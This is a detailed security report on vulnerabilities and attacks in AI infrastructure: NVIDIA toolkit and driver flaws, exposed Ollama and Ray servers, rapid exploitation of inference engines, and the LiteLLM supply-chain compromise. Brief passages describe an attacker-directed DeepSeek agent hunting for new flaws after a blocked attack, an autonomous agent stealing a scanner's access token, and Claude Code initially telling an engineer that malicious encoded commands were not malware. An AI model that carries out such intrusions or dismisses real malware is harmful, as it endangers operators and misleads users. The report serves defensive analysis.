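In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that Wiz had found in how the NVIDIA Container Toolkit handled compatibility libraries. These are CUDA files inside an image that help newer programs run on an older driver. The toolkit checked where the files were and then mounted them, making them appear elsewhere in the container's file system. A crafted image could change the layout between the check and the mount, so that the toolkit mounted the host's own files instead.

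The malicious container could then read every file on the host. It could not write to them directly, but it could command the host's container service to start a new container with full privileges. Wiz's researchers took control of a test host this way. They also found the flaw at cloud providers, where in some cases it exposed an entire cluster that several customers shared. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* rates the flaw's severity 9 out of 10, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) rates it 8.3.

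The fix in version 1.16.2 was incomplete. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, explains that it restricted mounts whose source was a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. An attacker could get around the restriction with shared storage and precise timing, and again mount host directories in the container. NVIDIA's security team had also noticed the gap, so Wiz withheld its technical details. Trend Micro's *NVIDIA AIツールキットの脆弱性「CVE-2024-0132」と「CVE-2025-23359」* reports the same problem and dates the first patch to 25 September 2024. The second flaw became public on 12 February 2025, so for 140 days operators who had installed the patch had little reason to think they were still exposed.

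Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed the second flaw by no longer mounting an image's compatibility libraries by default. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), operators could restore the old behaviour with a setting, but this removed the protection. Some had a reason to do so, because mounting the libraries lets them run new software on an old driver. Amazon's AWS describes machine images for its SageMaker service that keep the older behaviour by default. That alone doesn't expose one customer to another, since an attacker would also need a host that both of them use.

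NVIDIA brought the feature back in version 1.17.5 through a new hook, as NewReleases' *NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.17.5* shows. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* identifies this hook as the source of CVE-2025-23266. The hook ran with full privileges on the host but took some settings from the container image. Someone who built a malicious image could use those settings to make the hook load their own code and take control of the host. On a GPU server shared by several customers, that code could read or alter other customers' data and models.

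Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. Its severity score is 9.0, higher than the previous flaw's 8.3, partly because the attack doesn't depend on timing.

| Flaw | Severity | What a malicious image could reach | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 8.3 or 9.0 | All host files, then full control of the host | 1.16.2, incompletely |
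| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Host directories, with a possible route to full control | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Full control of the host | 1.17.8 |

### How a patched host can stay exposed

The first patch blocked one way to misdirect the toolkit, but a privileged program still worked on files that an attacker could rearrange. vLLM's incomplete fixes similarly blocked the reported attack route but missed others. Turning the feature off was a more thorough fix, but users needed the feature, and restoring it introduced a new flaw.

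A scanner that looks only for version 1.17.4 would therefore pass an unsafe host whose operator had switched the dangerous behaviour back on. Yupeng advised operators who could not update to use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of giving devices to containers, because it avoided the faulty code. But MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) shows that in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the third flaw affected only hosts in CDI mode, so operators who had chosen CDI instead of an update avoided the second flaw but were exposed to this one.

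Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit, with a severity of 8.5. It affects versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat ships the fix in 1.19.1. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) still listed no fixed version in mid-November and advised users to wait for one, so an operator who relied on that page would have missed an available update.

OffSeq found no reports of attacks on the 2026 flaw, and CISA recorded none for CVE-2025-23266 in an assessment made the day after that flaw was published. For CVE-2025-23359, CISA recorded only a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates an attack. Wiz, which sells a product that finds vulnerable hosts, calls CVE-2025-23266 a "systemic risk" to AI. Its warning applies most strongly to cloud services that run customers' own images on shared machines. A company that builds all its images and doesn't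 share its servers is at less risk, unless someone tampers with an image it downloads. Keeping the server off the public internet doesn't help in that case, because the attack comes inside the image.

More broadly, Wiz advises treating containers as a weak barrier and adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. The 2024 flaw was exploitable even under gVisor, Google's stricter container sandbox, although the last step of the attack needed changes on some systems.

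### What the driver bulletins contain

NVIDIA publishes driver fixes in batches, each with a security bulletin. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) relayed one bulletin on 25 July 2025, and the council relayed the next on 13 October. Others followed on 28 January and 19 May 2026. These dates are about eleven to sixteen weeks apart, which roughly fits NVIDIA's quarterly schedule.

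Most of the flaws described in these bulletins are mistakes in handling memory:

- GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025) describes a kernel-mode driver that could access memory outside its permitted bounds.
- Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Vulnerabilities Allows Code Execution and Privilege Escalation* singles out two flaws from January 2026. One is a use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory that it has already released. The other is an integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage and takes a wrong value. Both affect Windows, so they matter little to most inference servers.
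- The worst flaw of May 2026, CVE-2026-24187, is another use-after-free, with a severity of 8.8. The same batch included a race condition in the Linux driver, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations.

Nvidia's October 2025 GPU driver updates fixed nine flaws, five of them rated high, according to heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. For May 2026, TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws, most of them high-severity. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15 and rates all of them low.

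Cybersecurity Help also lists the attack route as local, which means that an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. That is a serious obstacle on a workstation with one trusted user. But a low rating is hard to justify on a shared GPU cluster, where every user can already run code, and so can a malicious package inside a container with access to the driver.

How long an operator receives fixes depends on the driver branch, a series of releases with the same leading number. According to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*, production branches get fixes for one year. Long-term branches get them for three years, though only "on a reasonable effort basis". New-feature branches, meant for early adopters, have no scheduled security updates.

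| Branch | Type | End of support | Newest CUDA family without an extra package |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 | CUDA 12 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 | CUDA 13 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | CUDA 13 |
| R610 | New-feature | August 2026 | CUDA 13 |

These dates come from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. Support for R535 ended about a month after the May bulletin. An operator still on that branch can install the May fix, but needs to switch branches to get fixes for later flaws.

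### Why driver fixes wait

Drivers, CUDA and frameworks have to match. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* lists 525 as the minimum driver for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13, and says that programs built for older CUDA versions keep working on newer drivers. An operator can therefore usually update the driver without changing the engine, but updating only the engine is harder.

NVIDIA's containers tie many of these versions together. *vLLM Release 26.07*, for example, combines vLLM 0.24.0, a pre-release of PyTorch 2.13 and CUDA 13.3.1. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Vllm:26.04-py3*, a user reported that an earlier image in this series would not run properly on driver 580.173.02. That driver meets the stated minimum for CUDA 13, but NVIDIA also warns that some programs need features from a newer one. The required 595 driver was not available as an update on the user's machine, and the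 reply recommended container 25.05.1 in the meantime. Going by the version numbers, that image was almost a year older, and an older engine usually has more known flaws. An old driver can therefore keep an operator from patching the software that depends on it.

If the versions match, the remaining obstacle is downtime. OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing in the United States, told its sites to install the May 2026 fixes "as soon as operationally feasible" and warned that some updates might need a reboot or a restart of GPU jobs. Before rebooting a machine, an administrator usually drains it by giving it no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish. A chat service with spare servers can do this a few machines at a time. A large training run is harder to interrupt, because its machines exchange results at every step and one missing machine can halt the rest. Developers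 can resume a run from a saved checkpoint, but they lose the work done since it was saved, and expensive GPUs sit idle during the restart.

Companies also test a new driver before deploying it. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Compatibility*, driver updates in data centres may follow a different testing and maintenance schedule from applications. The compatibility feature behind the toolkit's flaws exists partly for this reason.

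Some operators must also wait for a distributor to release the fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a fixed toolkit package for Amazon Linux on 20 July 2026, 19 days after the flaw became public. For another toolkit flaw, Vulners' *CVE-2025-23267* dates Amazon's update to 17 July 2025 and one from SUSE, a Linux distributor, to 25 November. The SUSE date comes from a vulnerability scanner's entry, so it indicates the delay only roughly.

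### No measured patch lag, and one revealing inventory

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long operators take to install NVIDIA's driver or toolkit fixes. The distributors' dates show when a fix became available to their customers, who may install it much later.

In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a 2026 forum post, a company that manages GPU servers for a financial-sector customer listed the driver on each type of machine. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives the fixed Linux versions as 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. Based on those versions, four of the seven configurations lacked the May fix. They cover 8 of the 11 servers, if each entry without a count is a single machine. One configuration used a 575 driver. The bulletin's index lists no fixed version for that branch, so the owner would have to change branches to get the fix.

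This is one fleet, and its network has no outside connection, so each update requires an offline transfer and formal approval. The company asked whether patching was mandatory, since the attack is local and the network is closed. Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to get code onto the machines, but a poisoned package or image that gets in anyway can use the unpatched driver to take over the host. The list still shows how uneven patching can be within one organization, because three of its configurations had a driver newer than the May fix.

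### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Some weaknesses are in the hardware, so a driver update cannot remove them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold someone else's data. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that this works on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. They produced eight bit flips, and in their most damaging example a single flip in a model's weights cut its image-classification accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker must run code on the same GPU as the victim, so the danger is mainly to people who share one. NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flip. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning inference by up to 10% and took 6.25% of the memory. It does not reliably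 correct several flips in the same small block, and many consumer cards lack it. GPUBreach, a 2026 successor from the same university, used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control access to GPU memory, then exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver, which an update can fix, to gain full control of the host.

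## What scans and attack records show about deployed systems

Researchers scan the internet to estimate how many operators run servers that strangers can reach. They observe attacks by running decoy servers, known as honeypots, and by investigating break-ins.

### Counting exposed Ollama servers

A scanner contacts many public internet addresses and records which ones reply the way a particular program does. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but a user can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries with Ollama open to the internet.

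Many of these hosts were online only briefly, and 36% appeared in the scan only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The 23,000 figure is a better guide than the total to what an attacker could find on a given day. The total may also count some machines more than once, because 56% of the hosts were on access providers' networks, and these providers often change their home customers' addresses.

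The number of exposed Ollama servers probably grew far less than the 22-fold increase that AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports. That figure comes from comparing about 25,000 servers in April 2026 with the 1,139 that Cisco Talos, a security research group, had found seven months earlier. But the SentinelLABS scan, which seems to have run through most of 2025, had already found a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, so Cisco Talos probably searched more narrowly.

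SentinelLABS writes that the exposed hosts often lack authentication but gives no percentage. The share was probably high, because the researchers could read each host's list of models and, on at least 201 hosts, instructions that removed the model's safety limits. A password requirement would normally have blocked this access. The study doesn't report software versions, so it can't show how many hosts had known flaws. An attacker may not need a flaw, since anyone can run prompts on an open server at its owner's expense.

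Over 48% of the hosts in the study advertised "tool calling", which means that a model can produce a request to use a tool. A separate program has to carry out the request, and a scan of Ollama can't show whether one is connected. The figure therefore doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that these hosts can execute code and use outside services.

Scans also miss every server on a private network, including most company clusters. An attacker who enters such a network through another machine may still find inference servers there.

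### How many Ray servers are exposed?

Estimates for Ray vary even more. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) puts the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at over 200,000 in one passage and over 230,000 in another, based on data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* gives a figure of just over 5,000, which it attributes to unnamed security scans.

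Honeypots could explain part of this gap. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers were honeypots, and they confirmed only some of the total as vulnerable or compromised. A honeypot may imitate Ray without running it, and one machine can imitate many services at once. Researchers had more reason to set up Ray honeypots after the first attacks became public in 2024, so honeypots may also account for some of the growth. The growth figures are also inconsistent. The text gives the earlier count as a few thousand, but a caption calls the rise to 200,000 tenfold, which implies an earlier count of about 20,000.

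The number of real, exposed clusters is therefore uncertain by a factor of 40 or more, but nobody disputes that attackers have taken over many of them.

### ShadowRay and the flaw that its maker disputed

Ray has an interface for submitting jobs, which can contain any code. For years Ray did not check who was submitting them, so anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run programs on the cluster. Researchers reported this as CVE-2023-48022, which became public in November 2023 along with four other flaws.

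Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed the other four but refused to call the missing authentication check a vulnerability, or even a bug. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run other people's code, so someone who reaches the interface and runs code gains nothing Ray didn't already offer. Anyscale says operators must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. The company also feared that a built-in password check would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect network security, but it promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

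Attackers quickly found clusters whose operators had not followed this advice. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described a campaign that Oligo named ShadowRay. Intruders mined cryptocurrency on the clusters and stole secrets from them. TechTarget reports evidence that one breach may have begun before the flaw was disclosed.

The dispute made the attacks harder to prevent. According to Oligo Security, most static scanning tools did not report the flaw because its CVE record was marked as disputed, so many development teams didn't know about it. There was also no fixed version to install. After the report, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet (Security Boulevard, *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework*, 2024).

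A second campaign, by different attackers, became public in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo Security found that the attackers submitted ordinary jobs and then used Ray's scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster. The attackers limited their mining to about 60% of the processors to avoid notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the mining program held 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Rival groups had broken into the same clusters and shut down each other's miners.

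The attackers distributed their software through a GitLab account until GitLab removed the account on 5 November. Five days later they were operating from GitHub. Taking down accounts did little to stop them while the clusters remained open.

Anyscale released Ray 2.52.0, the first version with token authentication, on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after promising the feature. It is off by default. The security company VulnCheck assigned a new CVE to that default, but the CVE programme rejected it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the setting was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and the new CVE conflicted with the older one.

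Official records of the original flaw still differ. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* marks it as disputed and lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) rates it critical and lists every version up to 2.49.2. A scanner that relied on either list would pass a newer Ray server even if its operator had never turned on authentication.

Anyscale's argument is right about how Ray works. Fixing a line of code can't make a service that runs its users' code safe to open to strangers, and a cluster on a well-guarded network was not open to these attacks. But the argument worked badly as a policy for software that many people install. The company knew by March 2024 that operators were exposing clusters by mistake, and requiring a token would have protected them.

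A later flaw also weakens the claim that a network boundary is enough. Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* how a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's laptop through a copy of Ray that accepted only local connections. The developer's browser sent the request from inside the boundary. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, and Saglam writes that token authentication would stop this kind of attack even if the browser's protections failed. Anyscale now recommends turning on token authentication and is working to make it the default.

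### From disclosure to the first attack

Ray's operators had years to protect their clusters, but in 2026 attackers targeted some other AI software within hours of a flaw's disclosure. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the most precise measurement of this delay, for LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory. LMDeploy users can include an image's web address in a request, and the server downloads the image. The server did not check whether the address pointed to the public internet or to the operator's private network, so an attacker could make it contact internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. This weakness is known as server-side request forgery (SSRF).

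Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up a decoy running a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy shortly after the advisory appeared. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory in its main database. Over eight minutes, the attacker sent 10 requests and tried to reach cloud credentials, databases and administrative pages.

The result depends on the date from which Sysdig starts counting. LMDeploy's developers had published the advisory on their own project page three days earlier, but Sysdig doesn't count from that date because people can find such advisories only by watching individual projects.

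| Starting point | Time to first observed attack |
|---|---|
| Advisory on LMDeploy's own page, 18 April | About 84 hours |
| Record in the National Vulnerability Database, 20 April | About 30 hours |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database, 21 April | 12 hours 31 minutes |

An operator who followed the project closely had three and a half days to update, while one who relied on GitHub's database had half a day. These times may be overestimates, because someone could have attacked a real server earlier. The decoy recorded only attacks on itself, and it was set up after the developers first published the flaw.

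Sysdig found no public attack code at the time and concludes that the advisory, which named the affected file and the missing check, contained enough detail to build an attack. It also says a language model could turn such an advisory into working code. That is plausible, but the requests don't show whether this attacker used one.

The case involves one flaw, one source address and one session. A second case involves MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments and managing models. SecurityWeek reports that the security company watchTowr saw attacks on another SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-64849, within hours of it being assigned a CVE number. The attackers stole cloud credentials from real servers. MLflow's developers had added a protection against SSRF in version 3.10.0, but attackers could bypass it until version 3.15.0.

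Two fast cases can't establish a typical time, and published times probably skew fast because security companies write about flaws that attackers use and seldom about those they ignore. The two cases do show that an operator can't count on having a week to install a fix, and that an engine isn't safe just because fewer people use it. LMDeploy, the less popular engine, has about 7,800 stars on GitHub, roughly a tenth as many as vLLM.

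Attackers have also begun to automate the search for targets. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed an agent running on the DeepSeek language model. The security company Palo Alto Networks counted over 460 targets, some attacked by the agent and others by hand. When one target's restrictive configuration blocked an attack on a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the agent searched on its own for flaws in other software.

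### Why a container's CVE count overstates the risk

Operators often judge their exposure with a scanner that checks the packages in a container against a list of known flaws. These scanners can return very long lists of matches for machine-learning containers, partly because much of the software inside is never used.

*Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang et al., 2024) examined 15 containers from TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA for code and packages that their workloads did not need. This bloat made up as much as 80% of a container's size and increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to 99%.

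The successor study, *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025), examined the compiled libraries of four frameworks. Across ten workloads, the researchers could remove up to 72% of the CPU code and up to 75% of the GPU code. Framework libraries contain code for several generations of GPUs, while a given server usually has only one generation. The study was mainly about wasted memory and time, and a smaller library doesn't necessarily have fewer exploitable flaws.

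A flaw in an installed package is dangerous only if the server loads the package and runs the faulty function on data an attacker can influence. SGLang's media module, for example, had serious flaws, but a server that only generates text never starts that module. A scanner that reads version numbers reports the flaws whether or not the module runs.

Unused code carries some risk. An attacker who got past SGLang's pickle filter could use dangerous objects from any installed package, so removing unneeded packages would leave fewer such objects available. But a tool that removes code because a few observed workloads didn't use it may delete something that an unusual request needs later.

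The same scanners can also report too little. They would miss the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV that exposed vLLM servers, and a Ray cluster that runs the latest version without token authentication. A CVE count is therefore a poor measure of how easily an attacker could break in. Evidence that attackers have already used a flaw is a better reason to fix it first.

### AI software in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

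CISA keeps such evidence in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. When it adds a flaw, US federal civilian agencies must fix it by a set date. Several pieces of AI software have entered the catalogue:

- LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, has at least three entries. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports one from May, and two more followed in June and September.
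- Langflow also has at least three. *CISA adds Langflow, Trend Micro bugs to KEV* covers CVE-2025-34291, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) covers CVE-2026-55255. CISA added CVE-2026-9198 on 5 August, according to The Hacker News.
- CISA added the MLflow flaw on 19 August, as Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms.
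- Saglam dates the Ray entry to 17 August. It concerns the browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, and not the disputed flaw behind ShadowRay.
- Starlette, the web package that vLLM needs, entered on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).
- MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, entered in late November, according to NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*.

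Most of these are tools that surround a model, such as gateways and application builders. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which combines CISA's catalogue with other exploited flaws, had 1,825 entries at the end of November 2026. Its list of vendors does not include vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, PyTorch or NVIDIA. It does include GPUStack, which manages GPU clusters, and Marimo, a programming notebook, but these may appear only in the entries added from outside CISA.

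Attackers may prefer gateways because one gateway can hold the keys to many other services. The LiteLLM flaw from June was in a feature that let users test a connection to an outside tool before saving it. The test ran whatever command the user supplied, so anyone with even a low-privilege key could run commands on the gateway. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai combined this flaw with one in Starlette, CVE-2026-48710, to run commands without a key. When CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw, nobody had confirmed that attackers were using the combination.

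The catalogue's Starlette entry may apply to a vLLM server, but an operator who searched only for "vLLM" would find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the server had no exploited flaws. To use the catalogue properly, operators need a list of everything they have installed, including transitive dependencies.

A missing entry is also weak evidence of safety because CISA can list only attacks that someone has noticed and reported, and a company that finds an intruder on its inference server may tell nobody. LMDeploy was not in the catalogue when Sysdig published its record of the attack on it. Still, if attackers were widely exploiting many of vLLM's published flaws, at least one would probably be in the catalogue by now.

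The time CISA takes to list a flaw also varies widely. The Canadian advisory dates the MLflow problem to 17 August, two days before CISA listed it. CISA listed the Ray flaw 264 days after its fix and a full technical description had become public. CISA lists a flaw when it has enough evidence of attacks, which may have begun much earlier.

Once CISA acts, it now gives agencies little time to respond. They had two weeks to deal with the LiteLLM flaw in June. In August they had three days for the Ray flaw and two days for the Langflow flaw.

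## Machine-learning packages poisoned on public registries

CISA's deadlines of two or three days push operators to install new releases almost immediately. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into two new releases of LiteLLM, a model gateway that now has several entries in CISA's catalogue. The victims were operators who always installed the newest version. An earlier attack had poisoned a machine-learning dependency using a much simpler method.

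### A public package with a private name

The torchtriton attack of December 2022 used a technique known as dependency confusion. PyTorch's developers publish nightly builds, which are daily test versions, through their own package index. These builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on that index but had not registered on PyPI. Somebody else was therefore able to upload a package to PyPI under the same name without a stolen password. According to PyTorch, pip gave the PyPI copy precedence, so people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received that copy instead of the developers' package.

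The package contained a program that read environment variables, the user's login keys for other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent them out as encrypted DNS queries. DNS translates names into network addresses, and many firewalls let its traffic through. The program ran only when something imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen. The attack did not affect users of PyTorch's stable releases.

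PyTorch's team learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December. They renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't verify the deletion, and a harmless demonstration would not have needed to collect the contents of people's key folders.

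In 2026, attackers instead took over packages that people already used. PyPI's *Incident Report* distinguishes this from most malware on PyPI, which arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble a popular one. A careful user can avoid those packages by checking the name, but that did not protect LiteLLM's users, because the malware was in the real LiteLLM package.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

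The attack on LiteLLM probably began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy in their release pipelines, the automated systems that test, build and publish their packages. A scanner in a pipeline can often read the same passwords as the other steps.

According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a configuration mistake in the GitHub repository of the scanner Trivy in late February 2026 and took a privileged access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. It also changed nearly all the version labels on Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made component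 for running the scanner, to point to malicious code. Projects that specified an older version by its label therefore got the malware too.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they think a poisoned copy of Trivy then ran during a security scan in their pipeline, read the publishing credentials and passed them to the attackers, who used them to publish the malicious releases. They name three weaknesses in the pipeline: all its steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI and other registries, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version.

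The evidence for the Trivy step is weaker than most accounts suggest. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined logs from LiteLLM's pipeline between 19 and 24 March, and every sampled run had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the last clean version. LiteLLM's developers did not use the poisoned GitHub Action either. SOCRadar nevertheless writes that the malicious scanner came through the system's package manager, the channel Boost Security found clean. Boost Security still considers two other routes possible, a copy downloaded directly from GitHub and a container image, perhaps on a developer's own machine. It calls the Trivy connection a working hypothesis.

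The job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including PyPI credentials, cloud keys and the addresses of production databases, although a scanner that only looks for known vulnerabilities needs almost none of them.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* argues that trusted publishing, which replaces a stored token with short-lived credentials tied to a named pipeline, would have prevented the attack. It would at least have made this theft useless, since the attackers uploaded from outside the pipeline. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing afterwards, but in October 2026 attackers got the official pipeline to publish a malicious release, according to LiteLLM (2026).

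### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They had hidden their code in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, so the code ran only when a program imported that file. Developers who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models were not affected.

Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which also contained a file called litellm_init.pth. Each time Python starts, it reads the .pth files in its package folder. These files mainly list other places to look for packages, but Python also runs certain lines in them as code. Boost Security explains that a standard module does this before the user's program begins, and that the only way to opt out is to launch Python with a special option.

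Once LiteLLM 1.82.8 was installed, any Python program in the same environment could set off the malware, even one that had nothing to do with LiteLLM, because the malicious start-up file runs even if nobody imports the package it came with. A package that is merely vulnerable, by contrast, is often harmless if the server never loads it.

FutureSearch claims that the file ran during installation, and counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as an environment where the malware ran. This is probably a slight overstatement, because Python reads these files when it starts, and the process running pip started before it wrote the new file. The next Python process would trigger the malware, and on a build server one often starts within seconds.

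Both versions searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secrets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to web addresses that resembled those of LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx.

On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, the malware also read every secret in the cluster and tried to start a privileged container on each machine, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). It also tried to install a backdoor, so an intruder could still have access after an operator deleted the package. The stolen passwords would keep working until someone changed them.

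### The bug that gave the malware away

The start-up file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. That process read the same start-up file when it began and launched another. This loop produced about 11,000 processes on one computer and made it unusable.

The machine was the laptop of an engineer at FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, after a forced restart at 11:09. The assistant first attributed the processes to a fault in its own tools and said that the encoded commands were not malware. The engineer kept questioning it, and by 11:40 it had found the malicious file. At 11:58 they used a fresh download in an isolated container to confirm that PyPI was still distributing the file, and the engineer emailed PyPI's security team.

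The engineer had not chosen to update LiteLLM. A plugin in the Cursor code editor depended on it and had fetched version 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after its release. The engineer's own project was protected because it was pinned to an older version, but that pin did not apply to the plugin on the same laptop.

A GitHub user had also noticed and posted a public warning on LiteLLM's project page at 11:48. By then the attackers controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, and according to Boost Security they used it to close the warning 61 minutes later. They then flooded it with comments from hijacked accounts. Of the 334 comments Boost Security collected, 293 were stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" An operator who looked at the page that afternoon could easily have thought the developers had dealt with the problem.

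Version 1.82.7 had no start-up file, so it did not have this bug and might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the attackers had not then added one. They probably added the file to reach more machines, but it exposed them within the hour. The known cases may not be typical, since similar malware without such a mistake may never have been noticed.

Automated warnings came later still. Openwall (2026) reproduces the official advisory, which OSV published at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload. Scanners that relied on OSV could help operators find an infected machine but could not have prevented the installation.

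### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

Accounts differ on how long the malicious releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's analysis of the downloads at 46. PyPI's staff measured 2 hours 32 minutes. The first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and the rest of the time passed before they quarantined the package, which stopped further downloads. NHS England's alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), gives a later time still.

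| Source | Time of quarantine on 24 March (UTC) | Time since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| SOCRadar | About 11:19 | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | 13:11, if counted from the first upload | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| NHS England | 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes |

PyPI's figure is the most credible because its staff carried out the quarantine, and the two shorter estimates conflict with the engineer's successful download at 11:58. If PyPI counted from the first upload, it received its first report at 11:58, when the engineer wrote to the security team. FutureSearch's estimate of 46 minutes therefore contradicts its own record of the discovery.

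The download figures support the same conclusion. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, while LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions combined is about 1,700 a minute.

The 40-minute estimate, which articles from August still repeat, could mislead an operator checking whether a build server was affected. FutureSearch counted 46,996 malicious downloads in 46 minutes. If its count is comparable with PyPI's, about 60% of the downloads came after those 46 minutes. LiteLLM's advice was safer than its estimate, because the project told users to check every installation up to 16:00 UTC.

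### What the download counts measure

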